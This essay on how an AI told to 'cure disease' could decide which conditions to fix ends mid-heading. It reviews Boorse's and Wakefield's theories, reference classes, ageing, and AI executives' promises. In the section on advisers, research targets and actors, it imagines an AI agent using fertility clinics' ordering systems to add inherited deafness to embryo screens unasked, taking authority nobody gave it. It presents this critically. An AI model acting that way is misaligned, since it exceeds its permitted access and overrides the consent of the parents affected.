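# How an AI should decide which human conditions count as something to fix

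## What it means to ask an AI to fix human conditions

Doctors and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as a disease. Hospitals, insurers and research funders rely instead on lists, manuals and case-by-case judgment, which work well enough most of the time. The disagreement has become more pressing because the heads of several AI companies now predict that their systems will help end disease altogether. An AI that takes on this task needs some account, stated or not, of which human conditions are problems.

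Suppose a government tells a powerful AI, one more capable than human experts in most fields, to "cure all disease", and the AI must decide whether that covers five conditions. Malaria is an easy case because it destroys red blood cells, it kills people, and no one wants it. Autism is harder, because some autistic people and many parents want treatments while others regard autism as a way of being that society should accommodate. Inherited deafness limits hearing, yet many deaf people who belong to a signing cultural community do not think of themselves as ill. Old age wears down every organ, but it comes to everyone who lives long enough. Grief can leave a person barely able to function for a year, but most of us would worry more about a widow who felt none. Trying to cure all five would mean changing a great deal that people value, while treating only malaria would mean turning away people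 who are asking for help.

### The basic terms

A condition is any lasting state of a person's body or mind, whether good, bad or neither. Asthma and left-handedness are both conditions. A disease is a pathological condition, such as tuberculosis, and a pathological mental condition is usually called a "disorder". People disagree about what makes a condition pathological.

An impairment is a bodily or mental difference that limits some ability, as paralysis of the legs limits walking. A disability is a disadvantage linked to an impairment, as when a woman who uses a wheelchair cannot get into a polling station that has steps. Supporters of the medical model of disability see a defect in the individual that should be corrected, and would look first to her spine for the problem, while supporters of the rival social model would look to the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's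 *Concepts of Disease and Health*, activists in 1975 defined disability as disadvantage caused by a "contemporary social organisation" that takes little or no account of people with physical impairments.

An intervention is an action meant to remove, prevent or change a condition in a person. Surgery on the woman's spine would be an intervention, but building a ramp would not, because it changes only her surroundings.

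The wording of the instruction also matters. The constitution of the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. By that definition, a grieving person is not healthy, even if grief is not a disease. An AI told to make everyone healthy in this sense would have far more conditions to fix than one told to cure disease.

### Four questions inside one word

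People who call a condition a disease are usually answering four questions at once. Is some part or process of the body or mind failing to function? Is the condition bad for the person who has it? Would treating the person help more than changing their surroundings? Who has the authority to choose? With malaria, the answers all support treatment, so people don't ask the questions separately. With other conditions, some answers often support treatment while others don't.

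Impaired function and harm don't always occur together. Someone born with a single kidney lacks a working organ but may learn of it only from a scan for something else, and the missing kidney alone doesn't show that they need treatment. Grief hurts badly, even though the mind is doing what minds normally do after a death. Doctors already help people whose bodies and minds are working normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives is not treating a disease, although pregnancy and childbirth have killed a great many women. The prescription gives the patient control over her own life. An AI that helped only people with diseases would withhold care that good doctors provide.

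The wheelchair user's case shows why the choice of remedy is a separate question. Her spinal cord has failed and she may well want to walk, but a ramp will get her into the polling station this year and surgery will not. That depends on current technology. If an AI found a cheap and safe way to repair spinal cords, treatment would become the better remedy, even if nobody had changed their mind about function or harm.

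An adult with an operable tumour has the authority to decline surgery, provided she understands the decision. This is true even though the tumour is a malfunction, will probably kill her, and won't shrink with any change in her surroundings. When the patient is two years old, parents and doctors decide for the child, who lives with the result.

Hesslow argued in 1993 that whether a condition is a disease is irrelevant to most clinical decisions, because clinicians are trying to improve a patient's condition and need not settle what to call it. This is persuasive when a patient asks for help, since the request is good evidence that the condition harms them and that the clinician may treat it. The argument is much less useful to an AI told to fix conditions across a whole population, because no patient has asked for its help and "disease" may be the only word in its instructions that identifies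 what to fix.

### What AI leaders have promised

The most detailed promise comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He foresees the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and thinks that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. He thinks embryo screening would prevent most genetic disease and gene editing might cure most of it in people already alive. He also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years, though he distinguishes slowing ageing from curing disease.

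Alongside these cures, Amodei promises "biological freedom", by which he means that each person will control their own weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. A disease is defeated when nobody has it any more, whereas biological freedom is achieved when everyone can choose, including those who choose to stay as they are. Inherited deafness would disappear if it counted as a disease, but people could still choose it if it came under biological freedom. Amodei gives no rule for deciding which goal applies to a condition.

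Sorting conditions gets harder when Amodei turns to the mind. He writes that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of problems like addiction, depression, schizophrenia, "low-functioning autism", post-traumatic stress disorder, psychopathy and intellectual disabilities. These conditions have little in common. Depression is plainly bad for the person who has it, but it is less clear whom psychopathy harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging that a condition is bad for you from judging that your having it is bad for the rest of us, and notes a suspicion that people sometimes pass off the second judgment as the first. Amodei gives a reason to think psychopathy is bad for the psychopath, who he guesses typically has poor impulse control and poor economic prospects and spends significant time in prison. But other people imprison psychopaths,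 largely to protect themselves, so part of that harm comes from society's response.

Amodei guesses that most mental illness can be cured. He is less sure about conditions built into the structure of the brain, but suggests there might be a way to return an adult brain to a more malleable state and reshape it. He also expects embryo screening to prevent most mental illness, and concedes that screening for complex traits will be controversial.

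He also predicts that everyday problems nobody thinks of as clinical disease "will also be solved", such as a quick temper, trouble focusing, drowsiness, fearfulness and reacting badly to change. In stronger forms, trouble focusing and distress at change are among the traits psychiatrists use to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism. His forecast therefore depends little on the border between illness and temperament, and rests on the expectation that people will want relief. He does not think it ethical to coerce those who refuse, but he counts their refusal as a problem because he fears that the people least able to make good decisions may reject the technologies that would improve their decision-making.

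By November 2026 the promise had become blunter. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He left out the earlier condition that powerful AI must arrive first. The founders are more careful in their letter to the same investors. They write of "potentially curing" diseases and name cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness.

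Other AI executives have made claims similar to Amodei's. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, has said that AI could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). If Brockman is right, old age also belongs on the list of conditions to fix.

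Within days, doctors and drug company executives attacked the timeline. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, found the vision appealing but unlikely to come true. He thinks large gaps remain in human knowledge of biology and that randomized trials in people still limit how fast progress can be made, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026). Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was harsher about a similar claim, that AI could cure 90% of diseases within seven years. He said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a working drug, as reported in Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026).

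Leiden's figure covers tools Vertex has already tried, so it is weak evidence about much stronger ones. The objection about trials is better, though Amodei had answered part of it in 2024. He argued that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators move fast when a treatment works very well, as they did in approving the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. That reply is convincing for an infection but much less so for a drug meant to prevent dementia thirty years later, because the benefit takes that long to show unless researchers find a reliable early marker.

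People have argued about when these conditions will be eliminated, but rarely about which ones should be. Teslo, who has a background in biology, comes closer to questioning the goal in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026). Teslo calls curing disease a noble mission, but thinks that technology leaders who treat it as the one good that could redeem AI reveal "an impoverished conception of what human beings are". The choice of conditions is urgent even if progress is slow, because researchers have to pick their targets years before any treatment reaches a patient.

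### How a powerful AI differs from a doctor or a manual

A parent who distrusts one doctor's opinion on whether a shy child needs treatment can see another doctor, who trained elsewhere and may disagree. If both opinions come from copies of the same model, the second adds very little. Amodei, writing about courts, praises AI as the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". That consistency is valuable where decisions now depend on a doctor's prejudices. But it also means that a mistake reaches everybody, and that fewer dissenting doctors are left whose patients' outcomes might reveal it.

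Diagnostic manuals have also spread mistakes widely (psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1970s). But clinicians apply a manual unevenly, and an AI, unlike a manual, might order drugs and run experiments. AIs would not necessarily all share one view, since rival companies train different models and Amodei imagines groups of copies tuned for different tasks. How widely one view would spread depends on how many systems people use and how similar those systems are.

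Speed is the other large difference. The powerful AI Amodei describes works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but he lists anything that involves communicating with people among the things that stay slow however intelligent the AI is. That includes public argument about what to treat. If he is right on both counts, a century of treatments could arrive in a decade while the arguments about them continue at their old pace. Something similar has happened on a small scale with deafness, where gene therapy already gives hearing to some children born with one inherited form. A method for reshaping the brains of adults with intellectual disabilities would raise harder questions about consent, and an AI might find such a method before anyone had settled who may consent on their behalf.

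### Adviser, chooser of research targets, actor

How much this matters depends on the job people give the AI. Sometimes the AI only advises. If a mother asks a chatbot whether her autistic son's hand-flapping needs treatment, she can ignore the answer, ask his teacher or ask him. Amodei's idea of an "AI coach" that helps people become the best version of themselves is another example, although a coach that someone consults every day also shapes what that person thinks their best version is.

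An AI may also choose research targets. Amodei says he means a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments, not just a tool for analysing data. The targets that companies have announced so far are uncontroversial. Some of Anthropic's own drug research concerns rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy, and most of it has yet to reach human testing, as Ramesh reported. The drug design company Isomorphic Labs (2026), which Hassabis also runs, has internal programmes in cancer and immunology. An AI that ranked thousands of conditions by expected benefit would soon reach autism and deafness, and would have to estimate how bad each one is. If it put its effort into preventing autism and none into better communication aids, its ranking would limit the choices autistic people had twenty years later, even though it had forced nothing on anyone.

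Finally, an AI may act unasked. Amodei describes a milder case in his discussion of malaria, where gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. One or a few central actions would replace a campaign to treat millions of people individually. Humans would presumably give the order, but no villager could opt out. An AI agent with access to fertility clinics' ordering systems and a general instruction to reduce genetic disease could go further and add inherited deafness to the standard embryo screen without being told to. No parent would object, because no one would have asked them.

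An adviser can explain what is known about function, harm and remedies and leave the choice to the person who asked. An AI that picks research targets has to judge harm and remedies for whole groups of people, most of whom it will never hear from. The agent in the fertility clinics has gone further and decided that it has the authority to choose, possibly without considering whether it does.

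## Dysfunction: can biology alone draw the line?

Whether some part of the body or mind is failing to function looks like a factual question for biologists. If they could answer it for every condition, an AI told to cure disease could work from a list that did not depend on anyone's tastes or prejudices, and people with very different values could accept it.

Naturalists about disease think biological facts alone settle what counts as a disease. Normativists think calling something a disease is partly or wholly a value judgment. Naturalists say that when psychiatrists stopped classing homosexuality as an illness, they were belatedly following their own scientific principles. Normativists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, think moral and social values had shaped diagnosis all along. Which side is right matters a great deal for an AI, because it may come to know far more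 than we do about human bodies, but that knowledge would not entitle it to choose our values.

### Boorse's biostatistical theory

The most influential naturalist account is the biostatistical theory, which the philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977) presents in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*. Schramme (2014), in *Christopher Boorse and the Philosophy of Medicine*, suggests that philosophers of medicine must now either work within this theory or explain why they don't.

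Boorse begins with normal function, which he defines as the contribution a part or process typically makes to the survival and reproduction of the individuals who have it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping helps keep its owner alive. A single lucky accident doesn't count. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids being run over, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails.

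To say what is typical, we need a group to compare people with. Boorse calls this the reference class and defines it as an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine. Babies can't walk and men don't ovulate, but neither is a sign of disease, because each is normal for its reference class.

On this theory, a person is healthy when every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions at least as efficiently as is typical of the class. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of those functions below typical efficiency. A distance runner's unusually strong heart is therefore healthy. A man with haemophilia has a disease even if his family protects him from every scratch, because his blood would not clot properly if he cut himself.

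This definition doesn't mention suffering or what anyone wants, which helps Boorse with cases that simpler accounts get wrong. Being unable to regrow a severed leg is a serious limitation, but it is not a disease, because no human can do it. Well-controlled diabetes is still a disease because human bodies normally make insulin, but depending on fruit and vegetables for vitamin C is not, because human bodies don't normally make it. Short-sightedness is a disease even when it keeps a young man out of the infantry. Vets can also use the definition, because the health of hens depends on facts about hens, not on how much their eggs sell for.

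Malaria is plainly a disease by Boorse's test, and so is inherited deafness, since hearing is a typical human function. Boorse left mental conditions out of his 1977 argument and dealt with them elsewhere. To apply his test to autism or grief, we would first have to know which mental processes contribute to survival and reproduction, and how well they usually work.

### Why a disease need not call for treatment

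Boorse never meant his list of diseases to be a list of things to fix. His 1975 paper *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* separated disease from illness, which he originally defined as a disease serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating. Athlete's foot is a disease, but nobody would call a person with it ill. Calling a condition an illness supports judgments about treatment and responsibility that calling it a disease alone does not. Boorse later changed his account of illness, but he still held that whether a condition is a disease is a matter of fact and that what to do about it is a further question.

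The separation matters most where his theory has an unwelcome result. In *Decision and Discovery in Defining "Disease"*, Peter Schwartz (2007) discusses Boorse's 1997 replies to his critics and considers the possibility that some part of the brain typically produces attraction to the opposite sex. That part would contribute to reproduction, so on Boorse's theory its failure to produce such attraction would be a dysfunction, and homosexuality would be a disease. Boorse accepts that his theory may have this result, but he denies that it would make homosexuality bad or give doctors any reason to treat it. He points out that infertility is also a disease, although a person who wants no children may sensibly leave it untreated. For decisions about treatment, he suggests a second concept, "therapeutic abnormality", which would add a value judgment to the biological one.

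Boorse's critics raised colds and other minor infections as a problem for his account, because in these the body seems to be defending itself just as it should. He answered that cells are dying in the lining of the nose, and that the death of a single cell is enough for disease. Schwartz objects that many cells also die during menstruation, which is healthy. Boorse (2024) quotes his own earlier statement that a medically ideal human being, free of pathology at every level, is "nonexistent". An AI told to cure all disease in this sense could therefore never finish treating even one patient.

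Some philosophers would narrow the definition. In *A Domino Theory of Disease*, Fagerberg (2024) argues that some dysfunctions are clearly not pathological, and that biologists have principled grounds for picking out the ones that are, which she calls domino dysfunctions. Schramme defends the broad definition because people who disagree about whether a condition is a disease need something other than their preferences to argue from. That is a good reason to keep a theoretical concept of disease, but it does little to justify putting the concept in an instruction to a machine that acts. An AI that set out to fix the conditions Boorse's theory counts as diseases would be misusing the theory by Boorse's own account.

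### Where to put the cut-off

Even as pure description, the theory needs a cut-off for disease. Suppose doctors can score how well an organ works, and that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If disease begins two standard deviations below the mean, the cut-off is 70 and 2.3% of people fall below it, or about 182 million in a world of 8 billion. If disease begins 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the cut-off is 77.5 and 6.7% fall below it, or about 534 million. The higher cut-off counts about 352 million more people as having a disease without any change in their bodies.

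Boorse concedes that the distance below the mean at which functioning becomes abnormal "can only be conventionally chosen". He thinks the precise line is usually academic, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. That is true of kidney failure, but much less so of blood pressure, bone density or attention span, which vary continuously, so many people fall close to any line. A doctor can deal with a borderline patient by waiting six months and measuring again, but an AI that sets one threshold for everybody decides hundreds of millions of borderline cases at once.

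The cut-off also moves as people get healthier. Suppose an AI found a treatment that raised everyone below 70 to exactly 70. The mean would rise to 100.1 and the standard deviation would shrink to 14.7, so the line two standard deviations below the mean would fall at about 70.7. Everyone the AI had treated would count as diseased again, along with some people who had previously counted as healthy. Boorse could avoid this by fixing the standard in the past, and he does describe diseases as failures to reach the point where the rest of the species "has been for millennia". But then someone has to choose which past population sets the standard. A medieval standard would count as normal a good deal of ill health that we now expect doctors to treat.

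Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, calls the general difficulty the line-drawing problem and illustrates it with a 70-year-old man whose heart is failing. On average, a heart pumps out about 60% of the blood it holds at each beat. After a first heart attack, this man's figure was 50%, still in the normal range. When it fell to 20%, fluid leaked into his lungs and he could hardly breathe. If only 1% of men his age have hearts that weak, a purely statistical cut-off correctly classifies his heart as dysfunctional. But if 20% of them did, the same heart would count as normal, though those men would all be just as breathless.

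Some diseases are this common. Schwartz cites studies in which an enlarged prostate causes serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70, and in which 16% of people over 85 have dementia of the Alzheimer's type. A rule that always counts the bottom 2% as dysfunctional can also make the opposite mistake and classify healthy people that way. If every 20-year-old man's heart pumped out between 50% and 70% of its blood with each beat, none would have a heart problem, but the rule would still count the lowest 2% as having one.

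Schwartz would therefore let consequences move the line. The more damage low functioning does, the more of the range counts as dysfunction. He counts only significant losses in activities that have long been standard in the species, such as seeing, speaking or running, so a man does not have a disease just because he wants a more impressive heart. This handles both the common diseases and the healthy 20-year-olds, but Schwartz offers no simple rule for how far a given loss should move the line. Somebody must still judge how much loss is significant, and it is hard to see how to do that without some view of what people need their bodies for.

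### Diseases that nearly everyone has

Tooth decay looks like a counterexample to a theory based on what is typical. Almost everybody gets it, so a decayed tooth might seem normal. The first of Boorse's two replies is that his definition applies to each part of the body separately. Most people have a cavity somewhere, but not in the same place, so each cavity is still unusual for that spot on that tooth. He compares tooth decay to vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their pigment.

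This doesn't work for damage spread evenly across a population, such as lung irritation where everyone breathes dirty air. Boorse therefore adds a clause saying that a limit on functioning also counts as a disease if something in the environment caused it, however common it is. The clause makes the lung irritation a disease and gives a second reason to count tooth decay as one. It doesn't cover prostate problems or Alzheimer's disease, which Schwartz notes have no clear environmental cause. Boorse later discussed dropping the clause.

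The addition also has drawbacks. "Caused by the environment" separates outside damage from the body's own limits, but most human conditions depend on both. Boorse also accepts that his theory doesn't allow for a universal genetic disease. If every human being carried a gene that destroyed the kidneys at 60, kidney failure at 60 would be normal. Repairing the gene would, in Boorse's terms, be improving on human nature, so an AI instructed only to cure disease would have to leave the gene alone.

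### Choosing whom to compare

The choice of comparison group can matter even more than the cut-off. Suppose an 85-year-old scores 68 on the imaginary organ test. Compared with all adults, who have a mean of 100 and a cut-off of 70, this person has a disease. But if people over 80 have a mean of 80 with the same spread, the cut-off for that group is 50, and a score of 68 is comfortably normal.

Elselijn Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asked what justifies Boorse in using some reference classes and not others. If uncommonly heavy drinkers had their own reference class, the damaged livers typical of that class would count as healthy. We reject the class because we already know that heavy drinking damages the liver. But Boorse can't give that reason, because his theory was meant to determine which livers are damaged.

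Boorse calls an appropriate reference class "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma examines the phrase word by word. "Natural" doesn't exclude people with Down's syndrome, who occur in nature just as men do and, like men, share a recognisable set of features produced by genes. Frequency doesn't settle what is natural either, since short-sightedness is very common, while queen bees are rare and surely deserve a class of their own. "Uniform" doesn't exclude many genetic syndromes, which are uniform enough for a doctor to recognise at a glance. Nobody designed us, so "design" can't be meant literally. If it means whatever natural selection maintains, sickle-cell anaemia is a problem, because it is a disease even though natural selection has kept the gene for it in some populations, where one copy protects against malaria.

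Kingma then imagines a rival theory that is like Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Gay men function in the way typical of gay men, so the rival theory counts homosexuality as healthy. Both theories fit the same biological facts. Anyone who prefers Boorse's version because it gives the right answer about homosexuality must have known that answer beforehand.

She also anticipates his reply, based on something he wrote in 1997. Choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgment, but that doesn't make the concept of wood value-laden. Likewise, medicine happens to be about the distinction that age and sex classes produce, and a theory with other classes would be about something else. Kingma grants this and concludes only that the theory is value-free once the classes are fixed, but that choosing them is a value judgment.

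Naturalists have continued to defend their account. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) replies that the charge of circularity makes excessive methodological demands, and that naturalists can deny that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology. *A note on being healthy* (Wiśniewski, 2012) proposes choosing reference classes by their prospects of survival and reproduction. Newborns are a problem for this proposal because they can't reproduce and die more often than ten-year-olds. Men are also a problem because they die younger than women on average, yet we don't conclude that being male is a disorder.

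Biologists sort animals by age and sex for many purposes outside medicine, so Boorse did not invent these classes to get the verdicts he wanted. But biologists also sort by habitat, diet and ancestry. People who live high in the Andes have more red blood cells than people at sea level, so whether a given blood count is normal depends on which group we compare it with. Boorse himself thought that medicine might have to add race to age and sex. So the fact that a class is useful for one purpose does not show that it marks the border of health.

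### Ageing

Ageing is the hardest case for the theory because whether its effects count as disease depends entirely on the choice of reference class. Arteries stiffen and muscles shrink in everyone who lives long enough. Most 85-year-olds are healthy by the standard of their own age group, but nearly all of them have many diseases by the standard of 25-year-olds.

In 1977 Boorse concluded from his definition that decline with internal causes is not a disease if it is typical for the age group. He admitted that some medical sources disagreed, and that he could not explain why doctors don't always judge old age by its own standards, as they do infancy. In a 2014 reply to critics, he considered whether to count normal ageing as pathological, but otherwise left his theory unchanged.

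One way to do that is to hold every adult to the same standard. On the imaginary organ test, if the cut-off were 70 for everyone, about a quarter of people over 80 would count as diseased, instead of the 2.3% who fall below their own group's cut-off. If the common standard were a young adult's body, every woman past menopause would count as having diseased ovaries. Doctors currently regard menopause at 50 as normal and, as Schwartz notes, use the term "premature ovarian failure" only when it comes much earlier.

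Evolutionary biology does not settle whether ageing is a dysfunction. Schwartz describes theories on which natural selection favoured processes that help animals reproduce quickly but cause decline when they continue afterwards. On this view ageing has no function, and some writers have concluded that it is a disease that everyone gets. But the theories explain why old hearts weaken without settling whether an old heart should have to match a young one.

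The World Health Organization ran into the same difficulty when it revised the International Classification of Diseases, the codes countries use to record illness and causes of death. In the eleventh edition, ICD-11, it planned to replace an older entry for "senility" with "old age", listed under symptoms and signs rather than diseases. Some scientists who study ageing wanted official recognition of ageing as a medical target, hoping it would lead to funding and drug approvals. Other researchers and advocates for older people objected that the label would encourage discrimination and make doctors more likely to stop looking for treatable causes. The organization replaced the term with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", meaning a decline in the physical and mental abilities a person can draw on.

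Both sides of that dispute argued mainly about the label's likely effects, and neither had made new discoveries about the biology of old age. The replacement label is more precise, but it still needs a baseline for measuring the decline, and an AI would need one too. When Amodei distinguishes doubling the human lifespan from curing disease, he is in effect comparing old people with other old people. A company that compared them with the young could pursue the same research as a search for a cure.

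### Function as what natural selection favoured

Other naturalists define the function of a part as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Jerome Wakefield defines a mechanism's natural function as an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists and has the structure it does. On his account, a condition is a disorder only if it involves a mechanism's inability to perform its natural function and it harms the person.

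Defining function by evolutionary history has an advantage over defining it by what is typical in the population. If polluted air damaged every lung on earth, lungs would still have the function of absorbing oxygen, because that is why our ancestors' lungs persisted. The definition therefore needs no special clause for universal diseases. It also doesn't shift each time the population gets a little healthier.

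But natural selection may never have favoured some abilities that people value. Female orgasm, for example, may be a by-product of mechanisms that were selected for other reasons. If so, a woman's inability to have one is not a failure of function, however much it distresses her. Schwartz points out that Boorse's theory has the same problem if orgasm doesn't contribute to survival or reproduction. Boorse replies that doctors may treat her distress without calling it a disease, which is humane but again means that the definition gives them little help in deciding what to treat. Similarly, people have been reading for only a few thousand years, so natural selection can hardly have shaped any part of the brain for it, yet a child who cannot learn to read still needs help.

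The evidence about the past is also thin. Early human populations were small, and in small populations chance can outweigh selection, so biologists can't assume that natural selection favoured a given trait. For many diseases, they may never learn both which genes are involved and how selection acted on them. A single capacity can also have both benefits and harms. Abstract thought probably helped our ancestors cooperate and make tools, but it also lets people lie awake worrying about events that may never happen. Whether chronic worry is a malfunction or a side effect of abstract thought working normally depends on how specifically we describe the function of abstract thought.

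Even a complete record of the evolutionary past would not supply a cut-off between function and dysfunction. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants of a trait, whose bearers leave on average 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over the ones below it. Ranking lowest is not enough to make the 0.2 variant disordered, since it would lose that rank if a sixth variant appeared whose bearers left no offspring. We can settle whether a printer that manages eight pages a minute is faulty by looking up what the manufacturer intended, but natural selection provides no such specification.

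Counting offspring has another odd result. Autzen (2019), in *Survival, reproduction and health*, argues that if we measure how well a part functions by biological fitness, inherited breast and ovarian cancer syndrome does not count as a disorder. This is also a difficulty for Boorse's theory, which defines function by survival and reproduction and has to combine the two somehow. An AI that used fitness to identify disorders would miss women whom almost any doctor would want to help.

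Finally, a mechanism can work exactly as it did for our ancestors and still do damage in a new environment. A strong appetite for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but in a city full of cheap snacks it can lead to diabetes. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, notes that many of Wakefield's critics have raised the possibility that some mental disorders involve no inner dysfunction. An example might be fear that a child learned in a violent home and that persists in a safe one.

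Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth, proposes judging a part by how well it works in a benchmark environment. This explains why a healthy lung doesn't become diseased when its owner falls into a lake. But the appetite counts as healthy if the benchmark is the savannah and as a problem if it is the supermarket. The choice of benchmark also affects whether an AI would blunt the appetite with a drug or help a government change what shops sell.

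### Could machine learning find the classes?

If, as Kingma argues, philosophers pick reference classes with an idea of health already in mind, perhaps an AI that starts without one could find the classes in the data. Philosophers have considered this proposal, and the case against it depends on how the AI learns.

In supervised learning, people label examples and a program learns to predict the labels of new ones. A bird-spotting app learns from photographs labeled "toucan" or "flamingo". To learn about health this way, a program needs records labeled "healthy" or "diseased", and whoever labels them is already using some notion of health. The program may become very good at applying that notion, but it can't independently justify it. This is true even if the program is given every measurement ever taken, or measurements chosen at random, as long as it learns from those labels.

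In unsupervised learning, a program groups similar records without using tags. Suppose researchers give it the medical measurements of ten million people. If they set it to find two groups, it might separate men from women. With twenty, it might also separate children from adults and the middle-aged from the old. With five hundred, it might find pregnant women, endurance athletes and people with type 1 diabetes. Very low insulin production is typical of the diabetic group, just as a large uterus is typical of the pregnant one. The grouping doesn't show that diabetes is an illness and pregnancy is healthy. The researchers also chose the number of groups and which measurements to include.

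The data also have gaps. Programs that detect skin cancer have done worse on dark skin, probably because their training images included too little of it. Eight of the ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the American market between 1997 and 2001 posed greater health risks to women than to men. An AI that learned what is typical from such records would reproduce their gaps, and someone would need a theory of bodies and of fairness to notice them.

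Much of this criticism would not apply to a far more capable AI, which could gather better data, notice which groups were missing and run experiments to fill the gaps. AI systems now also propose mechanisms and give reasons, and stronger ones will do it better, which weakens critics' complaint that learning programs find correlations without explaining them. The case for human judgment should not rest on the failings of the clustering programs of a few years ago.

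Kingma's objection is harder to answer because it holds even if the biology is fully known. An AI with a complete causal model of every human body would know how quickly a certain man's liver breaks down toxins, how he compares with all men, with men of his age and with other heavy drinkers, and how long he would live under each possible treatment. It would still have to choose a comparison group before it could call the liver normal or diseased, and measuring the liver further wouldn't determine which group to choose.

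More intelligence would help define disease if there were a hidden fact to discover. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which people had been referring to for centuries without knowing it. An AI might similarly find that the conditions doctors call diseases share some deep property. Schwartz doubts it, because scientists have found more variety among diseases as they have learned more about them. He concludes that any sharp definition is a decision and not a discovery. He could be wrong, and an AI that was much better at biology than any human might show it. But Boorse's separation would still hold, because knowing what "disease" refers to wouldn't settle whether a particular person is better off without one.

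An AI can do a great deal without the definition. It could tell an 85-year-old woman who scores 68 that she is typical for her age but well below most adults, explain what she is likely to be unable to do at that level, and offer her a treatment that would raise her score. She could accept or refuse without either of them deciding whether she has a disease.

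## Harm and values in the definition of disorder

Boorse kept harm out of his definition of disease and left doctors and patients to decide which diseases matter. Wakefield made harm a requirement, so an AI using his definition would have far fewer conditions to fix. But it would first have to know what is bad for people, which Wakefield thinks depends partly on their culture.

### Wakefield's two requirements

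Under Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis, published in 1992, a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements. First, an evolved mechanism must have failed. Second, the failure must harm the person or deprive them of a benefit, as judged by "the standards of the person's culture" (quoted in Ereshefsky 2009, *Defining 'health' and 'disease'*). Wakefield thinks biologists can check the first requirement without making a value judgment, but the second requires one. A condition can meet both requirements, only the first, only the second, or neither.

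| | A mechanism fails | No mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Malaria | Grief, poverty |
| **Harmless** | A small red dot on the skin | Brown eyes |

Malaria is the only disorder in the table, because nothing else there meets both requirements. The red dot is on Wakefield's own abdomen, and Boorse (2024) quotes his description of it in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*. A capillary grew out to the skin instead of joining other capillaries as it should have, so something did go wrong, but the dot doesn't hurt and his clothes nearly always cover it. Grief hurts a great deal, although nothing has failed. Poverty can do as much damage as many illnesses, but it isn't a state of the body or mind.

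Wakefield (2014) wants a principled way to tell normal suffering from mental disorder, so that critics can say when psychiatrists are diagnosing too freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Horwitz suggested in 2007 that American psychiatrists had done this with depression by treating ordinary sadness as an illness. An AI that accepted the distinction could still comfort a widow or help her sleep, but it would not aim to eliminate grief.

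Because Wakefield's definition requires harm, an AI working from his list of disorders, unlike one working from Boorse's, could also stop once the remaining faults did no harm. Ereshefsky describes a rare kind of brain lesion that gives people a strong desire for fine food. The lesion is damaged tissue, so on Boorse's theory someone with it has a disease. Wakefield can say that this person has no disorder, because a love of fine food does no harm.

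Boorse replies that doctors recognise many harmless diseases. Dermatologists tell patients that common warts and "senile warts" are harmless, but their textbooks list both as skin disorders. Many serious diseases also do no noticeable harm for years. Emphysema is a kind of damage to the air spaces of the lungs, and Boorse concludes from a pathology textbook that as much as half the population has some of it. In a survey of American adults, only 18 in 1,000 had been told by a doctor that they had emphysema. Boorse argues that if harm is part of the definition, most people with this damage don't have the disease that pathologists say they have.

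Boorse is probably right about how doctors talk, but the practical problem is worse. An AI that waited for harm before acting would miss tumours and narrowed arteries when they are easiest to treat. Wakefield could count the risk of future harm as a harm, but nearly all damage carries some risk, so somebody would have to decide how much is enough. *A risk-informed concept of disease* argues that medicine increasingly describes diseases in terms of risk, and that the people who set the thresholds rely partly on values, such as the economic payoff of making a diagnosis. Value judgments then determine where the disease begins, as well as whether it matters.

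### Whose standard of harm

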